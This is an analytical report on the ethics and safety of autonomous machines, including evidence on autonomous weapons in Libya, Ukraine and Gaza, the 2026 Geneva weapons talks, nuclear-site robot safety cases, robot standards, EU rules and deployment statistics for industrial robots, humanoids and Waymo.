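The most famous account of an autonomous attack is a short passage in a March 2021 report by the UN Security Council's panel of experts on Libya. It describes fighting in 2020, when government forces pursued the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries explosives and can dive onto a target. According to the panel, the weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to the operator.

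The passage does not show that a robot hunted down people on its own, although newspapers reported it as the first such case. "Remotely engaged" could mean that a person was in control, and the word "or" makes it unclear which weapons hit the convoys. The panel described what the Kargu-2 could do, but did not say which mode it was in during any attack or that it had killed anyone. Its maker, STM, later said that an operator has to press a button before the drone attacks. The company had reason to say this after the bad publicity, but it also had reason to advertise the drone's autonomy earlier.

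Both accounts could be true if the weapon had an autonomous mode that nobody used. Specialists remained divided. In 2022, a year after the panel's report, the political scientist Denise Garcia told the roboticists' workshop that autonomous weapons had not yet been deployed.

### Navigation, tracking and target selection

Reports from Ukraine often use "AI drone" for machines that do very different jobs. The ethical difference between these jobs is large.

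| Function | What the software does | What a person still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Finds the way when satellite signals fail, for example by matching camera images to a map | What to attack and when |
| Target tracking | Keeps the drone on a target that the operator has marked, even if the radio link fails | What to attack, but perhaps not whether to abort |
| Target selection | Searches an area and chooses something that matches a profile | The area, the profile and when to launch |

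Reports of autonomy are best supported for navigation and tracking. Both are valuable because radio jamming often cuts a drone's contact with its pilot in the last few hundred metres. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported in March 2025 that such autonomy raised the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. There is no public count of launches and hits to check this against. Even accurate hit rates would not show whether the targets operators marked were lawful.

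Tracking can weaken the duty of precaution even though a person chose the target. If a child runs towards a marked vehicle after the link to the operator has failed, nobody can call off the attack. The risk is much greater when a weapon acts autonomously for several minutes near a village than for a few seconds near a trench.

The evidence for target selection is much weaker. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its drones had carried out a small number of attacks without human oversight, but this is the manufacturer's own claim. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets by itself, citing the computer found inside. Wreckage is better evidence than a company's claim, but this account came from Russia's enemy, and the presence of hardware that can run such software does not prove that the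 drone chose the target in any particular attack.

The latest news reports still differ on how certain it is that lethal autonomous weapons have been used. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) treats their use as established. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* is more cautious. It cites activists' claims that drones able to strike independently have appeared in some conflicts, and adds that these drones are not widely used.

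Software can also select targets without firing anything. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported, from interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers said they sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a name before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and said that analysts checked targets independently. If the officers were right, a person approved every attack but exercised very little judgement, and a rule that only requires human approval would not have prevented that.

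### The US directive

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but some categories are exempt, including certain supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attack. A senior official can also waive the reviews for urgent military need.

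The directive's testing requirements are stricter than its phrase about judgement. Developers have to show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The published tests of Arkin's governor did not show this. But the directive does not require the department to publish the results, so outsiders may not know whether any weapon has met the standard.

### The Geneva talks of 2026

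International talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. The draft of December 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To achieve this, it said states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They should also prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission, and make sure that someone can deactivate it or that it can disable itself.

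Engineers could turn several of these into runtime limits. A weapon could carry a boundary, a timer and a counter, and shut down when it reached any of them. These limits make the weapon's behaviour easier for a commander to predict, and they don't require it to understand ethics.

The experts adopted a final text on 4 September 2026. In the machine-generated transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, their chair calls the result "monumental", while Austria complains that important paragraphs were removed at the last minute. The ICRC had already objected that the July draft contained no ban on targeting people and no longer included the restriction to objects that are military by nature.

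States also disagreed about what they had accepted, so their agreement on the words "human judgement and control" is weaker than it sounds. Türkiye said that the references to human control created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control, according to another United Nations transcript. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions, claimed that autonomous weapons had humanitarian advantages, and wanted each state to choose its own form of control.

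In November, a review conference had to decide what to do with the text. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Existing law still applies to these weapons, but no treaty deals specifically with them.

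### Human control of nuclear launch

Governments have gone further on nuclear weapons, though mostly through declarations. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment with the United States that year. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia did not join either statement.

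The American wording is broader than the one agreed with China because it includes the information that reaches the president. This matters because a person can control the final decision and still rely on a false warning. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because he doubted the system and thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. A person with two minutes to decide and no independent information may add little protection.

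None of these promises includes inspections, and it is hard to see how a rival could verify the software in another country's command system. Officials can still use the promises as a standard for their own designs.

### A dispute over AI models

In February 2026, the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let the department use the company's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that current AI models were not reliable enough to power such weapons. The department declared the company a risk to its supply chain, and Anthropic sued.

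Each side had a reasonable point. Elected governments should decide how their armed forces fight, and an army cannot easily depend on a supplier that may veto a mission. But a developer that knows its product is unreliable should not sell it for a job where errors kill people. Amodei's statement was unusual evidence, because companies rarely lose a customer by understating what their products can do. The statement is still a maker's judgement, though, and is not backed by published tests of the models in weapons.

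OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department. The contract language OpenAI published barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law or department policy requires human control. This protection is limited, because Directive 3000.09 does not require human control of every attack and the department can rewrite its own policy.

### What secrecy hides

An evaluator would want to know how many attacks an autonomous weapon made, which functions were active, what it hit, and how often it wrongly attacked someone. Armed forces have good reasons to withhold some of this, though doing so also hides failures. For example, an enemy who knows that a weapon ignores ambulances can paint a red cross on a lorry to protect it. Even the Geneva draft only encouraged states to share voluntarily how they conduct legal reviews, subject to national security and commercial confidentiality.

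Some evidence never reaches the armed forces either. Tracking software is most useful when the radio link fails, which is also when the operator stops receiving video. A drone that returned to base could keep a record in an ethical black box, but a drone that attacks by crashing would probably destroy the box, so it would have to transmit its record before the link failed.

For these reasons, battlefield reports can't settle whether the 2021 claim is true of weapons. Armies clearly use navigation and tracking software, while published tests of ethical software for weapons have not gone beyond simulation. This fits the claim, but secret tests could have gone much further, and outsiders don't know how many weapons select their own targets.

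Investigations can reveal a great deal when governments allow them. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing its two crew. The battery's software had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and a person had approved the shot. A British inquiry found that the classification criteria were too broad, that the jet's identification signal had probably failed, and that the Patriot crew had little time and had been trained to trust the system. The victims' government was an ally that could demand answers, which is rarely the case when a drone kills civilians.

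Armed forces could also publish some test results without revealing how to defeat a weapon. By the formula that Kalra and Paddock used for cars, about 300 independent trials without a mistake would give 95% confidence that a weapon wrongly attacks fewer than one in 100 of the protected people or objects it meets. Three hundred trials is a modest number for a defence ministry, but it is difficult to make them realistic, with smoke, damaged vehicles, frightened civilians and soldiers who surrender in ways the designers did not expect.

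## Safety cases and standards, with nuclear sites as the strictest test

The operator of a nuclear site has to justify a robot before sending it in, whereas armed forces can keep a weapon's test results to themselves. In Britain, the operator justifies the robot with a safety case, a structured argument that it is safe enough for the job. Inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can examine the argument and reject it.

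A safety case applies to one job in one place. Anderson and Dennis (2023) point out in *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* that an analysis of a robot's behaviour must cover the specific task and location to be sufficient. A robot that has worked for years in a warehouse would need a new safety case before it could patrol a store of radioactive waste.

### One claim about a robot in a waste store

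A safety case consists of claims, arguments for them, and the evidence behind the arguments. This invented example is for a robot that inspects drums of waste:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The robot will not damage a drum by driving into it |
| Argument | The navigation software may steer badly, but a separate safety system measures the distance to the nearest obstacle and stops the robot in time |
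| Evidence | A proof of the stopping logic, measured braking distances, trials with obstacles in unexpected places, and failure rates for the sensor and brakes |

An inspector might find the evidence weak, for example because engineers measured the braking distance on dry concrete and the store's floor is often damp. The claim could also be false even if the evidence is sound. If the lidar scans at ankle height and the drums overhang their pallets, the robot could pass every trial with cones on the floor and still hit a drum.

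Anderson and Dennis built a larger example for a hypothetical robot boat that surveys a pond where spent reactor fuel lies under more than 10 metres of water. Their top claim, that the robot is adequately safe, depends on claims about choosing a robot over the alternatives, the hazards, the design, the applicable standards and the site's safety management. They list several hazards, including splashes from the propellers and a breakdown after which the robot cannot be retrieved, but work through only collision in detail.

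### Radiation dose against robot failure

Doctors and regulators measure the health risk from radiation in sieverts. British law limits most radiation workers to 20 millisieverts (mSv) a year. Even below that limit, employers must keep risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Under a 1949 court ruling about a coal mine, an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

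A robot can reduce workers' radiation dose by entering radioactive areas in their place, but it can increase that dose if it fails. The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) discuss this trade-off in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). Their example is a glove box, a sealed chamber in which people handle hazardous material through built-in gloves. The risk that an AI system damages the chamber may be negligible compared with the dose that workers avoid. The regulators still advise designers to plan how to recover from a failure.

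Suppose a worker receives 0.1 mSv on each inspection of a store, and the site carries out 200 inspections a year. The workers' total dose is 20 mSv a year. A robot then takes over the inspections, but each time it breaks down, the crew that retrieves it receives 5 mSv in total. The yearly total falls to 10 mSv if the robot breaks down on 1% of inspections, but rises to 40 mSv if it breaks down on 4%. The robot reduces the total only if it breaks down on fewer than 2% of inspections (0.1 / 5).

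The total dose also doesn't show how much each person receives. If ten inspectors share 20 mSv equally, each receives 2 mSv, but one person who fetches the robot alone could receive 5 mSv in an afternoon. A site could therefore lower the total and still treat its recovery crew unfairly.

This calculation needs a breakdown rate, and the three regulators wrote that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. Operators can often avoid such calculations, because they usually satisfy ALARP by following established good practice and use cost-benefit analysis only where that practice does not fit. But World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector* quotes ONR and the Environment Agency as finding little established good practice for regulating AI, so an operator who wants to rely on AI for safety may need the calculation but lack the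 failure probability it requires.

### Guards that do not depend on AI

The simplest solution is to let the AI steer the robot without relying on it for safety. Anderson and Dennis's first method surrounds the boat with whiskers. When a whisker touches something, it presses a switch that cuts power to the propellers. Engineers know such switches well enough to estimate how often they fail. If this guard failed once in 1,000 uses, even an AI that steered at the wall on every trip would cause only about one unguarded collision in 1,000 trips.

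The AI still has to be reasonably good. Anderson and Dennis warn that using the guard constantly would wear it out and encourage operators to ignore it or switch it off. Uber's engineers had likewise disabled the emergency braking built into the Volvo in Tempe while their own software was driving.

Their second method lets the boat steer away from an obstacle instead of stopping. An AI model checks camera images for obstacles, while a conventional sensor, such as an ultrasonic one, checks for them separately. If either detects something, a rule-based program takes evasive action. Suppose that each misses 5% of obstacles and raises a false alarm in 5% of clear situations, and that their errors are independent. Together they would miss only 0.25% of obstacles but raise false alarms in 9.75% of clear situations. That trade-off is worthwhile in a pond, where a false alarm delays the boat by a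 few seconds.

The safety claim rests on the conventional sensor and the rules, which engineers can verify, rather than on the AI model. Anderson and Dennis thought the whiskers could be used immediately but that the second method needed better verification tools. They concluded that autonomy need not keep a robot off a nuclear site. Their first method makes the case by giving the AI no responsibility for safety, which works because a collision produces a simple physical signal. A microswitch cannot detect that a patient has refused her tablet, so a care robot cannot use this method to avoid relying on its perception.

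### Published principles for hazardous environments

Luckcuck, Fisher and colleagues (2021), in *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, recommended a similar arrangement months before the 2021 workshop. They advise developers to put a "governor" that people can analyse between a machine-learning component and the rest of the robot. They also recommend checking each component as rigorously as its importance requires, combining proofs with simulation and physical tests, monitoring the robot while it works, and tracing each requirement through to the finished system.

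Some of their principles cover ethical issues other than injury. Developers should consult workers, include ethical hazards in the hazard assessment, and give priority to automating tasks that harm people, even when that costs more. They should also prevent monitoring from becoming surveillance. An inspection robot's cameras, for example, may record which technicians take long breaks. A designer can prevent this by limiting what the robot stores, without making the robot reason about privacy.

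### A verified nuclear inspection robot

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) applies these ideas to a small four-wheeled robot for routine nuclear inspections. Ordinary navigation software drives the robot between inspection points. A separate program, called an agent, reads the lidar, and its only rule is to request a stop if an obstacle comes within 5 cm. A third component passes the navigation software's commands to the wheels unless the agent has requested a stop, in which case it sends a speed of zero.

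The researchers used a model checker on the agent and a different proof tool on a model of the third component. They then ran the robot in a simulated waste store and in a laboratory with cones and barrels, moving some of them during the trial. The robot stopped whenever it detected an obstacle inside the limit, but the paper does not report the number of trials. In simulation, the navigation software brought the robot too close to obstacles so often that the researchers had to adjust it. Even then, the agent had to intervene several times.

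The safety requirement is that the robot stops immediately, but Benjumea and colleagues proved only that the agent eventually believes it has stopped, because the model checker cannot handle timing. The agent adds that belief itself right after sending the stop command, so the proof would hold even if the brakes had failed. With an obstacle 5 cm away, a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking at 1 metre per second squared, the robot would hit the obstacle if it were moving faster than about 0.23 metres per second. A safety case would therefore need measured stopping distances as well as the proof.

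The agent also shares a lidar and a computer with the navigation software, so a single fault could disable both. Benjumea and colleagues say a final version should separate the two systems. They add that stopping is not always safe, because the robot might stop beside a hazard.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes an illustrative patrol robot with the same problem. The robot slows down when radiation passes one threshold and halts at a higher one. Halting keeps it from driving further into danger but leaves it in a highly radioactive place, from which workers may have to fetch it. The controller also ignores the operator's commands once radiation is high, which prevents an unsafe override but also stops the operator from driving the robot out. Even when the robot follows these rules correctly, they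 could increase the dose to workers.

Abeywickrama and colleagues wrote software that turns verification results into a diagram of claims and evidence and updates it when the results change. This would save work and prevent copying errors, but it cannot correct a badly written property. They describe one property as guaranteeing that warning-level radiation always triggers the slower mode. The formula requires only that the two occur together at least once in each run, so a robot that failed to slow down at a later warning would still satisfy it. The design may still be sound, because a separate check links every reading to the right speed. But an inspector who trusted the description would accept a stronger claim than the formula supports.

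### Robots at Sellafield and Fukushima Daiichi

The robots that work on nuclear sites usually have much less autonomy than these prototypes. Sellafield, in north-west England, accounts for about 85% of Britain's nuclear waste, and its staff take hundreds of swabs a day to check for contamination. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *New robot swabbing technology trialled for the first time at Sellafield* describes a trial in early 2026 in which Spot, a four-legged robot, took a swab in an area containing radioactive material. An operator moved a hand controller, and software converted the movements into commands for Spot's arm. Blue chalk stood in for the contamination. The trial showed that a person can take a swab from a distance, but it did not show that a robot can decide where to swab or when to turn back.

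At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, where three reactors melted down in 2011, radiation near the melted fuel is too strong for people to work there. The plant's owner, TEPCO, has used remotely controlled robots and has had to abandon some that got stuck. In August 2024, an attempt to retrieve melted fuel with a telescopic device stopped because workers had arranged the device's push pipes in the wrong order. That November, the device retrieved the first sample, about 0.7 grams of the estimated 880 tonnes of debris in the reactors. Human control prevents some robot errors, but people can still make mistakes, and they still had to work near the reactor to set up the equipment.

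In both places, robots protect workers while people make the decisions. The 2021 organisers named nuclear energy production as one of their four domains, but the evidence there mostly contradicts their claim. Benjumea and colleagues describe the use of autonomous robots at nuclear facilities as still limited, partly because of regulation, but also because radiation damages electronics and thick walls block radio signals. Still, few autonomous robots have entered nuclear sites before engineers could justify their use.

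### Nuclear regulators and AI

The 2024 joint paper sorts AI systems by how much they do without human supervision and how badly a failure could affect safety. The most demanding category covers systems that act before anyone can check their output and could do serious harm if they fail. In this category, either the AI must work properly or a more robust system must contain its failures. The regulators recommend the simplest technology that can do the job, and say that testing alone cannot give much assurance about most AI systems.

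They also warn that an apparently harmless system can create risk indirectly. An AI that recommends less maintenance on a turbine could cause it to shut down more often, which would put extra demands on the reactor's safety systems. Human supervisors may distrust a good system or, as in Tempe, stop paying attention. The paper is not a set of requirements or official guidance, and a use that one of the three regulators accepts may not satisfy the others.

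British rules set goals instead of prescribing technologies, so the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) allows operators to use AI if they can justify its safety and security. In March 2026, ONR updated its plan for regulating AI, which includes tables that relate deployment risk to a system's autonomy and the consequences of failure (ONR, 2026). Two months later, ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) described a seven-month project in which regulators and industry examined uses of AI in computer vision and data classification. It mentions faster reduction of hazards at old facilities as a possible benefit.

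ONR is also revising the principles its inspectors use to judge safety cases. According to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026), public consultation ended in September and ONR expected to publish the final version in December 2026. In its plan for 2026/27, ONR promises to be "less risk-averse and more open to innovation". That could benefit workers who now receive radiation doses doing jobs a robot could do. But the failure rates are still missing, so the case for a robot will still depend on how well other systems contain its mistakes.

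### Robot standards compared

Most robots never need a nuclear safety case. Their makers more often show that they have followed a standard, which is a published set of requirements or recommendations. The main standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the British Standards Institution and the IEEE, an engineers' association. The last column of this table describes behaviour that each standard would not necessarily prevent.

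| Standard | Edition | Evidence from the maker | What a robot that meets it could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, industrial robots | 2025, in two parts | Risk assessment, tests, and reliability figures for safety functions | Film workers all day without their consent |
| ISO 13482, personal care robots | 2014, with a successor for service robots in draft by 2025 | Risk assessment, calculations and tests for collisions, falls and other physical hazards | Ask a patient to take her tablet every five minutes from a safe distance |
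| BS 8611, ethical design | 2023, replacing 2016 | An assessment of ethical hazards and measures to reduce them | Deceive a patient, if its maker judged the remaining risk acceptable |
| IEEE 7001, transparency | 2021 | Evidence that the robot reaches a stated level of transparency for each group of people | Treat her badly and explain accurately why |
| ISO 25785-1, robots that balance actively, including humanoids | In preparation | Not yet settled | Not yet settled |

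ISO 10218 requires the strongest numerical evidence. For many safety functions, the maker has to show that a dangerous failure would happen less than once in a million hours. Where people work beside a robot, the standard also limits the force of contact with different parts of the body. These limits are based on tests of when healthy adults began to feel pain, so they are a poor guide to what would injure a frail 90-year-old.

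ISO 13482 is closer to the needs of a care home and covers hazards from wrong autonomous decisions. In principle, these could include a medicine robot misinterpreting a refusal. But the standard is about physical safety, so it covers a wrong decision only if it could injure someone or damage their health. A decision that humiliated a resident but posed no such risk would fall outside it.

Humanoids need a different approach to emergency stops. Cutting the power makes most industrial robots safe, but it may make a two-legged robot fall on whoever is beside it. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, reported that humanoids were due to leave their safety cages within 18 months, although standards for using them without fences were far from ready. He cited an industry executive who thinks humanoids are about a decade behind automated cars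 in collecting data from failures. The article is a short summary and names no standard, but it is consistent with the fact that ISO 25785-1 is unfinished.

BS 8611 covers the widest range of ethical considerations. Its 2016 edition defines an ethical hazard as a potential source of ethical harm, which is anything likely to compromise psychological, societal or environmental well-being. Examples of hazards include deception, loss of privacy and excessive dependence on a robot. BS 8611 is a guide, so it makes recommendations rather than setting requirements for certification. A maker could identify the risk that a patient mistakes a robot for a person and respond by adding a line to the instruction leaflet. This would be evidence that the maker followed a responsible process, but it wouldn't show whether the patient understood.

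Compliance with IEEE 7001 is easier to test. The standard sets levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for users, bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators and legal experts. At a middle level for users, a person can ask the robot why it just did something and get an immediate answer. At a higher level, the person can ask what it would do in a given situation. Such answers would help a nurse discover that a robot never registered a patient's distress. But a high level shows only that people can find out why the robot behaved as it did.

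### European machinery and AI rules

Two European Union laws will make some of this evidence compulsory. The Machinery Regulation covers most robots sold as machines. The AI Act adds duties that depend on how a product uses AI, but in July 2026 the EU postponed those for high-risk systems.

| Date | Rule that begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The AI Act bans certain practices, including exploiting a person's age or disability to distort her behaviour in a harmful way |
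| 2 August 2026 | AI systems that interact with people must make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies to new products |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties apply to listed uses, including emotion recognition (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties apply to AI built into products under EU safety laws (originally August 2027) |

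The amendments were also meant to reduce overlap between the two laws, so a robot that counts only as machinery may meet most of its AI requirements through the Machinery Regulation. A care robot that is also a medical device faces further rules. Neither law applies to weapons.

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems include risk management, good data, record-keeping and human oversight. They are broader than most robot standards because they cover risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. But they may have the unwelcome effect of discouraging makers from building care robots that recognise distress. Software that infers distress from a patient's face counts as emotion recognition, so a maker could avoid some duties by leaving it out. Software that detects pain does not count, because the Act treats pain as a physical state.

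The Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment when machine learning with "self-evolving" behaviour performs a safety function, though makers may dispute whether this covers a model that stops learning before sale. It also requires some safety software to record data about its decisions and keep the data for a year. This record resembles Winfield and Jirotka's ethical black box, but it covers only decisions that affect safety.

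### Conformity and ethical capability

A robot that meets all the current standards is probably less likely to crush someone's hand and probably has thorough documentation, but neither is evidence of ethical capability. The research that informs standards has a similar emphasis. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published since 2021 and found that most concentrated on physical safety, with less work on cybersecurity, standards or ethics.

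One provision of the Machinery Regulation comes closer to covering ethical capability. Where relevant, autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour must respond to people "adequately and appropriately" and tell operators what they are going to do and why. It would be hard to call a robot's response appropriate if it ignored a patient's refusal. But the regulation doesn't say how to judge whether a response is appropriate, so a maker and an inspector could reach opposite conclusions about the same robot.

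A safety case could supply the missing test. *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments* sets out a method for building one for robots that work in changing surroundings, and the same structure could support an ethical claim. A maker might claim that its robot stops asking after a patient refuses twice. The argument would be that the robot recognises refusals in speech and gesture, counts them correctly and then calls a nurse. The evidence would have to include refusals by patients like those in the home, some of whom cannot speak clearly, and the number of refusals the robot missed. Someone would also have to decide how many missed refusals are tolerable, and patients are more entitled to a say in that than the maker is.

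## Counts of robots, studies and rules: how wide the gap is and why

A safety case covers one robot doing one job. The 2021 claim is about robots in general, so testing it also requires knowing how many robots work among people, how often they succeed, and how much researchers have studied robot ethics.

### Growth since 2019

The first two rows of this table come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association that publishes long-running figures (IFR, 2020; *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, 2026). The third row comes from Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025, but commercial deployments remain limited* (2026). Waymo and its parent company, Alphabet, announced the figures in the last row.

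| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots in operation | 2.7 million (2019) | 5 million (2025) |
| Industrial robots installed in a year | 373,000 (2019) | More than 600,000 (2025) |
| Humanoid robots produced in a year | Fewer than 2,000 (2024) | More than 20,000 (2025) |
| Waymo's paid driverless rides per week | About 50,000 (May 2024) | More than 400,000 (February 2026) |

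The stock of industrial robots grew by about 85% in six years, while Waymo's weekly rides grew eightfold in less than two years. Industrial robots are far more numerous, but they matter least to the claim that deployment has moved faster. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) notes that most deployed robots are single-purpose industrial machines that repeat tasks such as spray-painting cars. A fence removes most of the risk such a machine poses to people nearby.

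Much of the growth in robots in public places came after the workshop. In 2021, Waymo's only driverless service open to the public was in the suburbs of Phoenix, and companies sold very few humanoids. The organisers' description of deployment therefore fits 2026 better than 2021.

Service robots, which work outside manufacturing, are harder to track. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports sales of almost 250,000 professional robots in 2025, nearly half of them for transport and logistics, and 34.2 million consumer robots, mostly for household jobs. It also reports that consumer sales rose by 37%, which implies about 25 million in 2024, but a year earlier IFR had reported close to 20 million for 2024. Comparing the totals from the two reports would give growth of 71%. IFR strongly discourages such comparisons, and the discrepancy probably arises because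 the sample of manufacturers changes each year.

Sales growth is also a poor measure of the need for ethical capability. Sales of surgical robots rose by 57% to 8,400, but surgeons control most of these machines and make the decisions.

Estimates for humanoids differ even more. For 2025, the research firm Omdia counted roughly 13,000 shipments (Ngo, 2026), Counterpoint Research estimated 16,000 installations (Robotics & Automation News, 2026), and IDC (2026) put shipments above 18,000. All three firms agree that numbers are rising fast. Another firm counted 19,100 shipments in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier (GDN Online, 2026). Forecasts for the whole of 2026 range from just over 50,000, in The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1 led by Agibot*, to the 82,000 that Rachman and colleagues cite.

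### Shipments, pilots and unsupervised use

IDC found that more than 85% of humanoids deployed in 2025 were for performances, education, data collection or guided tours. Interact Analysis estimated that only about 10% of those produced, or roughly 2,000 robots, went into real-world applications. Most of these applications were small pilots that depended on government subsidies, strategic investors or the makers' business partners.

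Analysts disagree about whether this has changed. Counterpoint found that over 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, data collection or research, according to the Hindustan Times. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) cites a rival firm's estimate that over 70% were for industrial or commercial use. Both figures could be right if the second firm counts robots rented out for entertainment as commercial.

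American makers were further behind. Figure, Apptronik and Agility Robotics each shipped only tens of humanoids in 2025, and Tesla was still testing its own internally, according to IT Brief Australia.

In one of the better-documented pilots, a Figure robot at BMW's plant in South Carolina moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts over ten months, according to BMW's account, reported by Market Business News. It ran for about 1,250 hours, so it moved about 72 parts an hour. The pilot shows that the robot could do the job, but because BMW added safety barriers and partitions, it doesn't show that the robot could work safely among people.

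Unsupervised use is even rarer. IFR says most current humanoid applications are specialised and often require teleoperation, and Interact Analysis expects most robots to remain only partly autonomous in the near term. The Hindustan Times describes companies that pay workers in low-wage countries to oversee small fleets of delivery vehicles. Among robots that operate around the public, Waymo's taxis are the clearest case of large-scale work without a person on board, though remote assistants sometimes help them.

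### How often robots succeed

Figure's robots completed 56% of their household tasks in tests in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour. Figure cautions that nobody has solved general-purpose humanoid robotics. The completion rate also doesn't measure how a robot treats the people it works for, such as whether it notices when someone wants it to leave.

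A robot can make each movement reliably and still fail at chores. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that acts correctly 99% of the time would make 100 mistakes in a day of 10,000 movements. If a chore took 58 movements and any mistake ruined it, the same robot would complete about 56% of its chores. To complete 99% of them, it could make only about one mistake in every 5,800 movements. Robots that can notice and correct their mistakes would not need to be so accurate.

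Robots' physical skill has also improved faster than their awareness of their surroundings. The Hindustan Times describes what Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, calls the "blind gymnast" problem. Robots learn athletic routines quickly in simulation but perform them as if blindfolded, and may crash when a kerb or a small child gets in the way. For these robots, the 2021 claim is right in a narrow but important sense, because their control software has advanced faster than their perception.

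### Counting the ethical work

Nobody seems to publish a count of deployed robots that have an ethical component, and any count would depend on how that is defined. If an emergency stop is enough, nearly all industrial robots qualify as implicit ethical agents on Moor's scale, but the number may be close to zero if the robot must weigh ethical considerations itself. The published accounts of the Munich planner, the Ethan aircraft agent and the SLEEC enforcement system all describe research prototypes.

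Nallur found in 2020 that researchers had concentrated their ethical software in very few domains and did not agree on which ethical theory suited which domain, or which technique suited which theory. Even the Andersons' early medical ethics program, which advised nurses on whether to try again after a patient refused treatment, was still a proof of concept that nobody had tested with users at work. Nallur thought it was a mistake to treat ethics as one general problem and suggested developing separate ethics for each domain. Later work has partly followed this suggestion, since the rehabilitation robot's nine rules are specific to its job.

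Most of the 121 humanoid-safety studies in Sárosi's review are about physical safety, but this is only modest evidence that researchers neglect ethics, because a review of safety engineering will naturally include more work on physical safety. The number of studies is also a poor measure of progress, since one good method for recognising refusals would be more useful than many papers calling for such a method.

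The size of the gap therefore can't be meaningfully quantified. Waymo's rides grew eightfold, but nobody can say how much ethical capability grew over the same period. The evidence can still show whether robots were doing a job before anyone had publicly tested the ethical capability it requires.

### Six proposed causes

One explanation is that buyers pay for robots that complete tasks and pay nothing extra for ethics. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* says that humanoids will have to match traditional automation on cycle times, energy consumption and maintenance costs, a list that omits how the robots treat people. But many of today's buyers do not seem to care much about task success either. Interact Analysis attributes the leading makers' sales to research demand, media attention and curiosity. Fortune (2026) cites Morgan Stanley's finding that many of China's humanoid orders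 in 2025 came from state-owned companies, for power plants, data centres or entertainment. Researchers could test the explanation by offering care homes two similar robots, one of which had passed a test for recognising refusals, and measuring how much more the homes would pay for that one.

Another possible reason for the gap is that some ethical requirements are too hard to specify, such as proportionality in war and "excessive" companionship in China's planned standard. Others can be stated clearly. The rule "Stay stopped while the school bus shows its red lights" is clear, but Waymo's cars still broke it because their software misjudged the situation. De Sanctis and colleagues turned nine care rules into working software. In these cases, the harder part was making the robot recognise when a rule applies.

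The lack of an agreed measure probably slows progress. Driving has a widely used measure, injury crashes per mile, and the evidence that robots outperform people is strongest there. AI models have become much better at refusing dangerous tasks since researchers began to score them on it. Both facts are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, since the models might have improved anyway. They also suggest that engineers can make progress with a partial measure before philosophers agree on a complete one.

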